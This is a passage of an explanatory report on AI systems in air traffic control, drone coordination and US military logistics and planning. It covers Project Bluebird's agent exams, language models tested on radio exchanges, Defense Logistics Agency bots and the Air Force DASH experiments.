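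The regional centres had backup lines, but the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the fault affected these as well as the primary lines. If each of two lines fails on one day in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will be down on only one day in a million. But if a single fault disables both on one day in 10,000, losing both becomes about 100 times as likely. Adding a third line wouldn't help much if the same fault could disable it too.

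The FAA had received similar warnings before. In January 2023 a damaged database file brought down the system that alerts pilots to hazards, and departures stopped nationwide for at least 90 minutes. *Thousands of flights were delayed or canceled* (Schaper, 2023) quoted Mike McCormick, a former FAA safety official, as saying that "there should never be a single point of failure". On the day SMART launched, a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey, and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. Bedford said that day that the network has only one backup when a fibre line is cut, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

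A national coordinator could become another shared point of failure. The lawmakers who objected to SMART's expansion asked what backups exist if it goes down. As long as SMART only gives advice, managers could return to their older tools, provided those tools still work and staff stay in practice with them. An error in its forecasts could be harder to notice than an outage. If 22 centres make their own forecasts, some will be too cautious and others too bold, but a mistake in a shared forecast can push them all in the same direction.

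After the ground stop, Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee sent the FAA a letter asking it to pause installing new routers until it had shown that backups take over properly and technicians can undo a faulty change. The letter also asked for independent validation, according to FedScoop's *FAA details $50B request as lawmaker pushback grows*. The same tests would suit SMART, and the FAA could run them by switching the software off in one region on a busy day and seeing how well the managers cope.

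## Software tested as an air traffic controller

SMART leaves separation to human controllers, who decide what to tell each pilot. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) explains that controllers' current tools predict flight paths and warn of possible conflicts but don't suggest how to resolve them. Researchers have tried to automate these decisions for more than 50 years and have come closest with ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that is not yet in operation.

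Carvell and colleagues blame much of the slow progress on researchers who simplify the problem to suit their preferred technique. A program may keep simulated aircraft apart very well because its designers left out wind, pilots who respond slowly and agreements with neighbouring controllers. Britain's Project Bluebird tries to avoid this by giving software much the same exam as trainee controllers. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that runs much of Britain's air traffic control. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes a modest aim of developing agents that could one day help and perhaps advise controllers.

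### A digital copy of the airspace

Nobody would let an untested program direct real aircraft, so the project built a simulator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes this "digital twin", a detailed copy of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The simulator draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 and on a live feed. The airspace has 32 basic sectors, which the centre combines into between 5 and 15 larger ones depending on traffic. One controller normally gives the instructions in each larger sector.

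A researcher chooses which sectors to simulate. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths, but when one enters a simulated sector, the software takes over its movement and an agent or a person can direct it. Instructions can change its heading, height or speed, or hand it over to the next sector. A simulated pilot carries them out after a realistic delay, and researchers can make the pilot misunderstand them.

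Aircraft of the same type respond differently to the same instruction because their weight, airline procedures and local wind differ. If every simulated Boeing 737 descended identically, an agent could learn exact paths that it would never encounter in real traffic. The simulator therefore varies each aircraft's performance within a range fitted to past flights, and uses equations of motion to rule out impossible paths. It also gives the agent a wind forecast but not the actual wind.

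Pepper and colleagues compared the simulator's most likely predictions with a week of real traffic. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the predicted rate of descent was wrong by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model. If even the smaller error lasted two minutes, an aircraft would be more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height, which exceeds the minimum vertical separation between aircraft. A controller therefore can't safely rely on a single predicted path.

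The simulator can run a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, which helps agents that learn by trial and error. But it simplifies the busy lower airspace around London's airports, and researchers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand. NATS used the technology in recruitment in autumn 2025 to assess trainee controllers (NATS, 2026).

### A trainee course for machines

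New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course, which includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to adapt the course for software. An agent can practise on the ordinary exercises as often as its developers like. The exam consists of three other exercises, each 30 minutes long, which the developers don't see beforehand.

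The exam covers four of the course's six areas: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Coordination here means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in logistics. Carvell and colleagues left out communication and human factors. The agents send their instructions through software, so they don't have to speak to pilots or understand them. The handover agreements are also fixed in advance, whereas real controllers sometimes have to negotiate them. These omissions make the exam easier in the parts of the job that most need human-like flexibility.

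An instructor watches each run, grades every area on a four-point scale and writes down the reasons. A separate assessor then reads all three reports and marks each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory mark in every area to pass. The assessor doesn't use a fixed points total, and so may forgive a small isolated slip but not a repeated flaw in technique.

To measure how much such judgements vary between examiners, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Instructors were about as consistent in judging software as in judging people. A small difference between two runs could therefore come from the examiner, but a change that appears in all three exercises,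 with written reasons, is harder to dismiss.

### Hawk and Falcon

The project tested two agents that choose instructions in very different ways. One, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. It works through a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. One set of rules keeps aircraft safe and resolves conflicts, while another shortens routes and gets aircraft to their cruising heights sooner.

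Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points with a height at each, and searches for the best combination without such a list of techniques. It generates many variations, scores them, and bases the next batch on those that score best. The score rewards safe and efficient paths, and every aircraft must leave the sector as agreed.

Carvell and colleagues report these final marks, where "pass" means that the assessor found the area satisfactory:

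| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the exit agreements. But its paths often looked unlike those an instructor would teach, and controllers working alongside the software would find it hard to check plans they didn't recognise.

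Hawk improved because its developers could act on the written reports. In January it missed three agreed exit heights, one by enough to affect two other sectors. It also seemed that its short-term plans did not account for the wider traffic. The developers changed its rules to prioritise exit heights, detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August every aircraft left the sector at the agreed height.

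This quick progress may overstate how well Hawk would handle unfamiliar traffic. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the August test probably reused those from January. If so, Hawk's developers had already read detailed reports of what went wrong on them, though Hawk itself hadn't practised on them. A fresh set of exercises would show whether the new rules work beyond these three.

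An account published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, attributes one agent's failure in the first trials to a lack of processing power rather than its logic. The developers planned to make its code faster and test it again. A good plan may be useless to a controller if it arrives late, as the real-time tests of language models also showed.

### Why keeping aircraft apart is not enough

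Hawk and Falcon both failed on safety, although the assessors' summaries include no case of aircraft coming closer than the permitted minimum. NATS teaches the stricter standard of *ensuring* separation, meaning that each instruction should leave the aircraft safe even if the controller says nothing further.

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other, 40 nautical miles apart, each at 450 knots. One is cruising at 30,000 feet, and the pilot of the other, at 28,000 feet, wants to climb to 33,000. They are closing at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they will be 5 nautical miles apart in 2 minutes and 20 seconds. By then the climbing aircraft has to be at least 1,000 feet above the other, at 31,000 feet or higher.

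If the aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, it will reach 31,000 feet in 90 seconds, well before the two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other. If it climbs at only 1,000 feet per minute, it will be at about 30,300 feet at that point, and separation will be lost. A controller who clears the full climb can still prevent this by turning one of the aircraft, but that depends on the controller noticing the slow rate in time, the radio working and the pilot reacting quickly. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany, after a controller noticed their conflict too late.

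The safer instruction is to climb to 29,000 feet and level off. The climbing aircraft will then pass 1,000 feet below the other even if the radio fails, and the controller can clear the rest of the climb afterward. This uses a little more fuel and requires one more radio call.

An assessor's summary for Hawk lists six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction that Hawk corrected only afterwards. Falcon also had several situations in which safety was "not ensured". A program that only counted losses of separation would have missed these problems and given both agents full marks on those runs, which is a good argument for using human examiners.

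### How Mallard tests a plan before acting

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent, Mallard, that makes the examiners' standard part of its planning. Mallard is meant for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided routes. Each route has a lane on either side, and the two lanes are 7 nautical miles apart. Aircraft must stay within 1 nautical mile of their lane, so two aircraft in different lanes remain at least 5 nautical miles apart even if both drift inward as far as the rules allow. The lanes also replace dozens of possible headings with a few simple choices.

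Every few seconds, Mallard takes the most efficient plan for each aircraft that is in the sector or due there within 15 minutes, and simulates all the plans together for up to an hour ahead, varying the wind and the pilots' reaction times. It also simulates a loss of radio contact in which the aircraft continue for 15 minutes without another instruction, so a plan that depends on further instructions during that time fails.

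If the simulation shows a conflict, Mallard tries remedies in an order based on expert advice. If two aircraft are meeting head-on at the same height, it might move each to the lane on its left, so that they pass like cars on a two-way road. It can also make an aircraft climb or descend, or match the two aircraft's speeds. After each change it simulates the whole sector again, because avoiding one aircraft may create a conflict with another. It can then try to fix the new conflict, making up to three changes in a row. If that fails, it goes back and tries a different remedy. With six remedies for each conflict, there are up to 6³ = 216 combinations of three changes. Mallard stops at the first safe plan, which may not be the most efficient one.

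Two features of Mallard deal with delay and instability. It ties later instructions to events rather than clock times, so it might tell an aircraft to return to its route once it has passed the other aircraft, however long that takes. And after moving an aircraft to the right, Mallard can't move it back to the left until the danger has passed, which prevents the kind of switching back and forth that made the fuel queues swing.

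If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and calls a human controller. Its developers count this as a failure. They would also return control to people, or use a different tool, if a storm made the lanes unusable. Mallard can't generate new kinds of manoeuvre, so it remains a narrow system, and people still have to handle unexpected situations.

The evidence for Mallard is still limited. Controllers who went through examples with the developers found most of its reasoning familiar. In early tests on a few simple exercises, it resolved conflicts without creating new ones, but Kent and colleagues had not yet given it the full exam. The exam would run in the same simulator that Mallard uses for planning. If that simulator overestimates how fast some aircraft climb, Mallard could choose an unsafe plan and the exam could wrongly show that the plan worked.

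### The planned live trial

The project's most ambitious test is a "shadow trial" with live traffic, which Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine Aerospace America. In 2026 an agent would receive, in real time, the same information as the controllers at Swanwick, home of the London Area Control Centre. It would direct digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its decisions with the controllers'. Data would flow only outwards from the control centre, so the agent couldn't affect a real flight.

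In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising". The controllers' comments also helped correct errors in the simulator, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

There seems to be no public report that the live trial has taken place. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* still listed the trial as an aim. It may be late, or the partners may have run it without publishing the results.

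Even a successful shadow trial would not show how real pilots would respond to the agent's instructions. If the agent turns an aircraft left while the real controller lets it fly straight on, the digital aircraft no longer matches the real one, and the simulator determines its path from then on. The trial could still show whether the agent can handle live traffic at full speed.

### Language models on the radio

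Project Bluebird's exam left out radio conversation, where language models might be expected to help. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested this in August 2026 with a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. They transcribed 36 exchanges between the pilot of a small Cessna and a series of controllers, then gave a language model the pilot's messages one at a time and had it reply as the controller.

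The researchers tested nine models with five sets of instructions, ranging from a simple description of the role to a long list of rules and examples. They tried each set with and without a complete transcript of a different flight. In half the conversations, the model saw its own earlier replies, and in the other half it saw what the real controllers had said instead. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 9 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 540 conversations.

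The main similarity score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that two messages share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the sample flight and the true history, averaged 0.31.

That is low, but similarity is a poor measure of safety. Suppose the real controller said, "Mike Tango, turn left heading two seven zero." A reply that changed only "left" to "right" would share seven of the eight words and score 0.875, although it could turn the aircraft towards another. The reply "Mike Tango, fly heading two seven zero" might be acceptable but would score only 0.8.

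Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.5, grade 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged about 4.1 for the use of aircraft call signs and for brevity, but about 2.1 for operational correctness. The models sounded like controllers but often gave the wrong instruction. This is dangerous because a listener may check a fluent message less carefully.

A human expert regraded 180 of the replies more leniently, giving them an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89. The expert still rated correctness below call signs and brevity, so the pattern doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strictness. The human grades are weaker evidence because they came from only one expert, who could see GPT-5.5's scores.

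More detailed instructions didn't help. The simplest set, used with the sample flight, scored 0.244, and the longest scored 0.159. Under the longest set, models tended to get stuck replying "Roger", and each such reply made another more likely. In one case, a model missed the moment to end radar service and pass the pilot to the next controller.

Replacing the models' past replies with the true history raised the score under the longest set of instructions from 0.159 to 0.224, and all nine models improved. It made little difference under the simplest instructions, and the average gain across all five sets was too small to distinguish from chance. The true history also led the models to invent figures for wind and air pressure, which real controllers often mention.

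The study shows only that these models can't direct a flight from the conversation alone. They had no radar, traffic or weather data, and no solver to work out a safe instruction. A human controller with only the pilot's words might also have struggled, but the study didn't test this. It covers a single flight, and the pilot's side of the conversation was fixed, so the pilot couldn't question a strange instruction as a real one would. The nine models are also well behind today's leading ones.

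Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that giving language models more elaborate instructions won't solve the problem and that the models need a connection to live operational data. For example, a program like Mallard could choose the instruction for the pilot, and a language model could put it into words. The language model could also read the pilot's reply and alert the program if the pilot couldn't comply. A mistake in either step could still be dangerous, so the software would have to compare the spoken heading and height with those in the plan.

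### Language models and small drones

Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, had language models decide how to keep simulated delivery drones apart on crossing and merging routes over Frisco, Texas. At each step, a small language model read a description of a drone's surroundings and chose whether the drone should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It couldn't turn the drone or change its height.

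Sharifi and colleagues wrote a program that made these choices by fixed rules, and used it to produce more than 38,000 examples. After training on them, the language model agreed with the program on 88% of new cases, up from 27%. In three simulated scenarios, the average number of near-collisions per run fell from 3.4–4.0 to 1.0–1.9. But only 52% to 77% of the drones under the model's control finished without a near-collision, which is far too few for real deliveries.

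The study also gives little reason to use a language model for this job. Sharifi and colleagues say the rule-based program keeps drones safely apart in all the simulated scenarios, so the language model was learning to imitate software that could already do the work. The model was also slow. It took about 0.2 seconds per drone, so about 2 seconds for ten drones, during which the faster type can fly about 90 metres.

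A language model may be more useful for turning a person's request into jobs for conventional software. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes such a prototype for rescue work and for monitoring sites such as power plants. A coordinator agent divides each request among four other agents, which handle schedules, maps, drone movements and summaries.

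Suppose a fire commander asks for a drone to inspect the eastern tree line. The coordinator sends the request to the map agent to find the place, and a conventional tool calculates its position. The movement agent selects an available drone and prepares the order. The operator sees a preview of the order and has to approve it before ordinary flight software carries it out. The summary agent then records what happened, so the commander can say "move it closer" without naming the drone again.

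This design closely matches the idea of a general coordinator for narrow systems, and an operator must approve each order before any drone moves. Merritt and colleagues have demonstrated it with real ground robots and drones, but they do not report how often it misunderstands a request or how often operators catch the mistake. They hope one person will be able to supervise a whole fleet. If each of ten drones needed a new order every two minutes, that person would have to check an order every 12 seconds while also watching the fire.

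## AI in American military transport and supply

The American military used AI to plan transport decades before today's language models. In November 1989, an exercise called Proud Eagle exposed many bottlenecks in the military's support systems. A year later, contractors and Air Force researchers proposed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They built a prototype in eight weeks, in time for the Gulf War of 1991. DART's first user was US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world.

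DART checked whether a transport plan was physically possible. Suppose a plan sends 12,000 tons of equipment by sea and allows ten days to unload it, but the port can unload only 800 tons a day. Unloading will take 15 days, however many ships arrive. If a second port can unload 400 tons a day, planners can send 4,000 tons there, and both ports will finish in ten days. DART connected planning programs to databases so that planners could quickly find such problems and try changes. They used it to move equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia, and many observers were surprised by how fast it could adapt a plan in a crisis.

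People often cite DART as proof that AI research pays, claiming that by 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI research in the previous 30 years. The claim seems to have started with DARPA, which had paid for both the research and the tool, and magazine articles repeated it in 2002 and 2004. It is best treated as an official's estimate, because the saving depends on what the same Gulf War deployment would have cost with the older tools, which can't be measured. Even if the claim is true, the savings came from a narrow system that could compare tons with port capacity but couldn't have read a letter announcing that a port had closed.

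### Transportation Command in the Iran war

By 2026 Transportation Command had software that could help with such letters. The command relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System during the war with Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship trackers, sensor readings and classified intelligence in one interface. Image-recognition models find and label objects in this data, including possible targets, because commanders also use Maven to prepare options for battle.

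Maven joins the data through what Palantir calls an ontology, a layer that connects records and models to the physical things they describe. For example, one cargo plane might appear as a tail number in a maintenance database, a mission number in a schedule and a dot on a flight tracker. If the ontology links all three to the same aircraft, a planner who selects the dot can see that the plane is carrying medical supplies and is due for repairs. Once engineers have made these links, every new app can use them, so linking the dot to the wrong tail number will cause the same error in every app.

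Before the war, the command's data scientists worked in a separate building and received requests by email. When the fighting began in February, the command moved them onto the floor of its operations centre, where staff brought them problems directly. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told them to deliver a first usable version of each tool within 24 hours. He told Vincent that they built roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks, and some of the prototypes are still in use. That figure, like the others about these tools, comes from the command, and it doesn't measure how much the apps helped.

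The speed helps Drexler's case against the supporters of general agents, because the weak point of his approach is the delay while a missing service is built. If engineers sitting beside the operators can build one in a day, a general coordinator has an advantage only during that day. But quick prototypes get little testing, and each one is another program that somebody has to maintain.

One tool addressed almost the same problem as the one posed by the foreign ministry's letter in the ten-aircraft example. The command's political adviser was receiving State Department cables that ran to hundreds of pages. A few could affect transport because they reported that a country was restricting use of its bases or airspace. The team quickly built the tool to search all the cables, summarise the ones likely to matter and answer questions about them.

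Such a tool identifies a message that matters, but the job also requires changing the flight time in the route planner from 2.5 hours to 4. In Samuelson's account, the tool produced reports and answers, so staff presumably still had to make that change themselves.

The most worrying mistake for this kind of tool is an omission. Suppose ten cables on a busy day contain new restrictions, and the tool has a 95% chance of catching each one. If its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of catching all ten, so it will miss at least one on about two such days in five. The adviser could not tell from the summary, because it would still look complete. The command could estimate how often this happens by having someone read all the cables the tool rejected on a few randomly chosen days.

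The team also used the tool on Maven's records of aircraft movements and cargo. Each morning General Randall Reed, the head of the command, could ask what had happened in the past 24 hours and, in about 15 seconds, get a summary that included the number of movements and how many were late. Samuelson said that four or five people used to spend hours on this.

Much of that summary needs no AI, since an ordinary database program can count late flights. AI becomes more useful when the general asks a question nobody prepared for, such as which delays had the same cause. The comparison with the old team may also leave out part of what the team did. People who compile figures by hand tend to notice when a base has reported nothing since Tuesday, but a program will detect the gap only if someone has set it to check or if it is unusually good at detecting missing data.

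The case for military use of language models is strongest for summarising. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, about possible military uses and assessed its answers. It did well at summarising a handbook and a mission report. For logistics, they concluded that a language model would have to work with other tools, and doubted that it would add much to existing inventory software. GPT-4 Turbo is now very old, and newer models can solve planning problems that it couldn't. But they still need other tools, because even an excellent model can't determine how many aircraft are late without access to the flight records.

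### The Defense Logistics Agency's bots

Transportation Command's tools gave people information, but the Defense Logistics Agency also lets software complete routine work. The agency supplies the American armed forces with fuel, food, spare parts and medical goods. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously at the agency, according to its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts.

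The word "agentic" may suggest more intelligence than most of these bots have. *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* (Molinaro, 2025), an article the Defense Logistics Agency published ten months earlier, also reported nearly 200 automations but called them robotic process automation. This older kind of software copies the steps a clerk takes on a computer. The agency has described it as suitable for repetitive, rule-based work, such as entering data or passing it between systems. The matching numbers suggest that many of the "agents" are the same programs under a newer name, though the agency may have upgraded some of them.

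The agency's Weapons Support branch gives the clearest account of what its bots do. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) reports that they notify suppliers, retrieve proof of delivery, produce reports, send referrals to the right office and tidy up records after the agency awards a contract. Across 20 uses, they completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours of work. That is roughly 14 minutes per record, a plausible time for a person to copy information between several systems.

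Molinaro estimates 300,000 hours a year for the whole agency. That averages about 1,500 hours per bot, which is less than a full-time employee works in a year. Roberts has said that a bot can do the work of more than a dozen employees, but that can apply only to the busiest bots.

The bots have become more autonomous. When the agency had about 20 of them, they could work only while a human operator stayed logged in to the network, Federal News Network reported. Some now run day and night. There seems to be no public list of which records each bot can change or when it needs permission.

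Most of the supervision the agency describes happens before a bot starts work. Employees who know how the job is done interview their colleagues, map each step and check which policies apply. They then test the bot on cases it should handle and cases it should not, and keep the test plans for auditors. This is a sensible way to supervise a program that follows fixed rules, because a bot that handles a delivery receipt correctly will handle an identical one correctly months later. This approach would be much less reassuring for a language model, which may answer the same question differently on another day, as Johansson and Riihonen found with Copilot.

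Purchasing is the clearest case of software acting on its own. Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) quotes Roberts as saying that the agency handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day. The software sends some orders to a person to fix, and Roberts said the next step is to avoid these interruptions.

He has good reason to want this. If the software rejected 5% of orders and each took 15 minutes to fix, the agency would need about 16 full-time people to fix them. But the rejected orders are probably the ones least like those the software was designed to handle. A price may have tripled, a part number may have changed or a supplier may have gone out of business. A general AI would be most useful for these orders, but its mistakes would also be hardest to catch. A cautious next step would be to let it investigate each rejected order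 and propose a correction, while a buyer still approved the purchase.

The agency's own descriptions don't make fully clear how much authority it wants AI to have. Mahoney (2026), in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*, reports Roberts's view that AI is not yet completely trustworthy and should help people make decisions, not make them itself. Chada (2026), in *The Human-AI Advantage*, a description of an agency video, likewise says that AI provides analysis and recommendations while people provide judgement, but also mentions "automating millions of acquisition actions". At 10,000 a day, the automated orders alone would pass a million in a little over three months. The two positions are compatible only if following a purchasing rule doesn't count as making a decision. That is reasonable for a box of screws, but less so for an order that commits the agency to an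 expensive part for years.

Roberts hopes to go further. In Google Public Sector's *From backlogs to battle-ready* (2026), an advertising feature, he called agentic AI "probably our holy grail" and said that the Defense Logistics Agency had about 55 AI uses in production and another 200 waiting. In the agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (March 2026), he spoke of the "digital employee" as something still to come. He also described a customer portal, linked to a virtual assistant, through which military units can track or cancel their own orders. Letting an assistant act on orders is riskier than having it explain their status, because a misunderstood request to cancel could leave a unit without a part, while a wrong explanation doesn't change the order.

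### A decision engine for the Marines

The Marine Corps is testing software that recommends what to send where. To check whether a deployed unit has everything it needs, a planner must search several databases, compare supply levels with maintenance records and build a spreadsheet. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that collecting the data can take several days. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, wants to find out whether software can collect the data and compare courses of action within hours.

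The software is Manifest, from Tagup, which received a $2.1 million contract modification for the work. Some Marine units already use Manifest for their own supplies, and the new test extends it to planning for the whole region. It holds data on more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts. For each course of action, it is supposed to estimate the effects on cost, operational risk and readiness (how much of the equipment is fit for use).

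Suppose a commander can send either 30 spare engines or 400 crates of smaller parts on the next ship. If maintenance records show that most broken vehicles are waiting for a cheap fuel pump, the crates would get more of them running. Jon Garrity, chief executive of Tagup, says regional headquarters have generally planned without such detailed records. Software that connects each repair to the stock and the suppliers could therefore improve plans even if it was no better at planning than the staff.

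Tagup, which sells Manifest, says it cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25% and the amount of material handled by 30%, without reducing readiness. Such savings can look safer than they are when deliveries aren't being disrupted. A clinic that uses 10 boxes of bandages a month, gets monthly deliveries and starts each month with 20 boxes could save money by starting with 12, and it wouldn't run out as long as deliveries came on time. But if an enemy delayed one shipment by a month, the clinic would be 8 boxes short. The Marines would learn more by testing Manifest's plans against simulated attacks on ships and ports and comparing the results with those of their own planners.

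Manifest also has a conversational interface, Argus, which lets users ask questions in plain language. Like the airlift interface that Yang and colleagues built, Argus could misinterpret a request. If a planner asks for the "best" way to supply an island and Argus interprets "best" as cheapest, the engine may correctly find the cheapest plan when the planner wanted something else.

### Generality and freedom to act

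These systems differ both in what they do with their results and in how much unfamiliar material they must understand.

| System | Summarises, recommends or acts | Did the work need generality? |
|---|---|---|
| DART | Recommends, by testing transport plans and possible changes | No, because the problem had fixed inputs |
| Cable tool | Summarises | Yes, because a cable can concern almost anything |
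| Daily transport summary | Summarises | Not for the figures, but partly for unexpected questions |
| Defense Logistics Agency's bots | Act on routine records | No, if they follow fixed rules as described |
| Automated orders | Act, and pass some cases to staff | Not for routine orders, but often for the rejected ones |
| Manifest | Recommends | Not for the calculations, but partly for questions in plain language |

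The tool that needs the most generality only summarises, and the software that acts needs the least, probably because general tools are harder to test. Staff can test a rule-based bot on nearly every kind of case it will meet, but nobody can test a cable tool on every message that an embassy might send. A general coordinator with authority to act would combine the cable tool's breadth with the ordering software's freedom, and none of these cases shows how well that would work. During the Iran war, people still did most of the coordinating. Transportation Command's operators recognised the problems and took them to engineers, who built narrow tools.

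### When the records are wrong

A coordinator, whether human or AI, is limited by the records it uses. Suppose a depot's database lists the 200 generators that a relief agency needs, but the depot lent 50 to another unit and nobody recorded the loan. A solver will find good routes for 200 generators, a plan checker will approve them, and only 150 will arrive. A more intelligent coordinator would do no better unless it had some reason to doubt the number.

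Automation can also keep an error in stock records from being corrected. Suppose a warehouse has 10 water pumps but its records show 40. Units request 10 pumps a week, and the software orders more when the recorded stock falls below 20. After the first week, the warehouse has no pumps left and its records show 30. It can't issue any more, so the recorded stock stays at 30 and the software doesn't reorder.

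| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps requested | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pumps issued | – | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pumps on the shelf | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pumps on record | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

After the first week the shelf is empty, but the record stays at 30 because there are no pumps left to issue, so the software will never order another. If a forecasting program measures demand by the number of pumps issued, it will also show no demand. Both programs are following their rules correctly, but together they hide the shortage.

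A coordinator could catch this by noticing that units keep requesting pumps that the warehouse supposedly has. A simple rule that flags any item with both recorded stock and unfilled requests could catch it too. A general-purpose coordinator would help more when the evidence is scattered, for example if an email mentions that a forklift crushed a pallet of pumps. Its best response would usually be to ask someone to count the pumps. It must not invent a plausible number, as the language models tested as air traffic controllers did with wind and air pressure readings.

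The Defense Logistics Agency has been trying to reduce such problems at the source. Molinaro reports that the agency cut its computer systems from 1,200 to 114 over six years. If any two systems might need to exchange data, *n* systems have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so the cut reduced these from 719,400 to 6,441, or by 99%. Most pairs never needed connecting, but removing those that did leaves a coordinator with less to manage. Better record-keeping may therefore eliminate some of the work that a general AI might do for a large organisation.

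The agency is still far from finished. MeriTalk (2026) reported in October that the agency was working towards a single authoritative source of data, so that staff wouldn't have to search several systems. It was also standardising processes, because inconsistent practices had made information hard to share. Standardisation matters as much as connecting the databases. If one warehouse records a part as available when it arrives and another does so only after inspection, their combined total will be misleading even if both count correctly.

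The agency handles roughly 13 billion transactions, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 1.3 million mistakes. Many would be harmless, but some weapon parts take two to five years to buy and deliver, so an error that hides a shortage could keep equipment out of service long after someone corrects the record.

Roberts argues against waiting for perfect data, since people already make decisions without it. He is right that the fair comparison is with the current staff, who use the same records. But an experienced clerk may know that one depot's counts are always late and phone to check. Software that places 10,000 orders a day can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices, unless someone has built the clerk's knowledge into it. Marcus Miller, who builds bots for the Weapons Support branch, told Skelton he had learned from the work how much depends on clean data and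 clear policy. He also found that a process has to be well defined and consistently followed before anyone can automate it.

War makes the data worse when it is needed most. Roberts has warned that enemies can attack the communications that AI systems depend on. If a Marine unit on a remote island loses its connection for three days, its last stock report will stay on the planner's screen and look like a current one. Showing the age of each figure would help. A coordinator could also estimate how much the unit has used since the report, but the report wouldn't show that a missile had since destroyed half the fuel.

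The agency is also exploring automatic identification technology, which would track stock electronically and update the warehouse system. In November 2025, the agency was still working out the requirements. More reliable stock counts would improve the plans of every program that uses them, including the simple ordering rule that never replaced the pumps.

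## AI in American military planning

Even with accurate records of the available aircraft, fuel and weapons, someone has to decide how to use them. In the US Air Force, air battle managers do much of this work during an operation, matching targets and other problems with the forces that can deal with them. Since April 2025, the Air Force has run a series of two-week experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test whether AI can help these managers.

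Each DASH experiment focuses on one decision from a list the Air Force drew up in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that this list, the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, breaks command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. For example, a battle manager must decide whether an unknown object should become a target, which weapon to use against it and what else the operation needs. The Air Force hopes to have a "microservice" for each decision, a small program that does one job and that other software can use. This closely resembles Drexler's collection of bounded services.

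### Three experiments in 2025

The first experiment was about which actions are possible, permitted and desirable when something appears on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Henley (2025) gives the official account in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Four companies and a team of military programmers wrote software for American and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, the average decision took a seventh as long. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid answers, with about the same error rate.

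Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the battle managers used the software only after they had fought one such battle without it. If half the crews had started with the software, the Air Force could have separated the effect of the software from the effect of practice.

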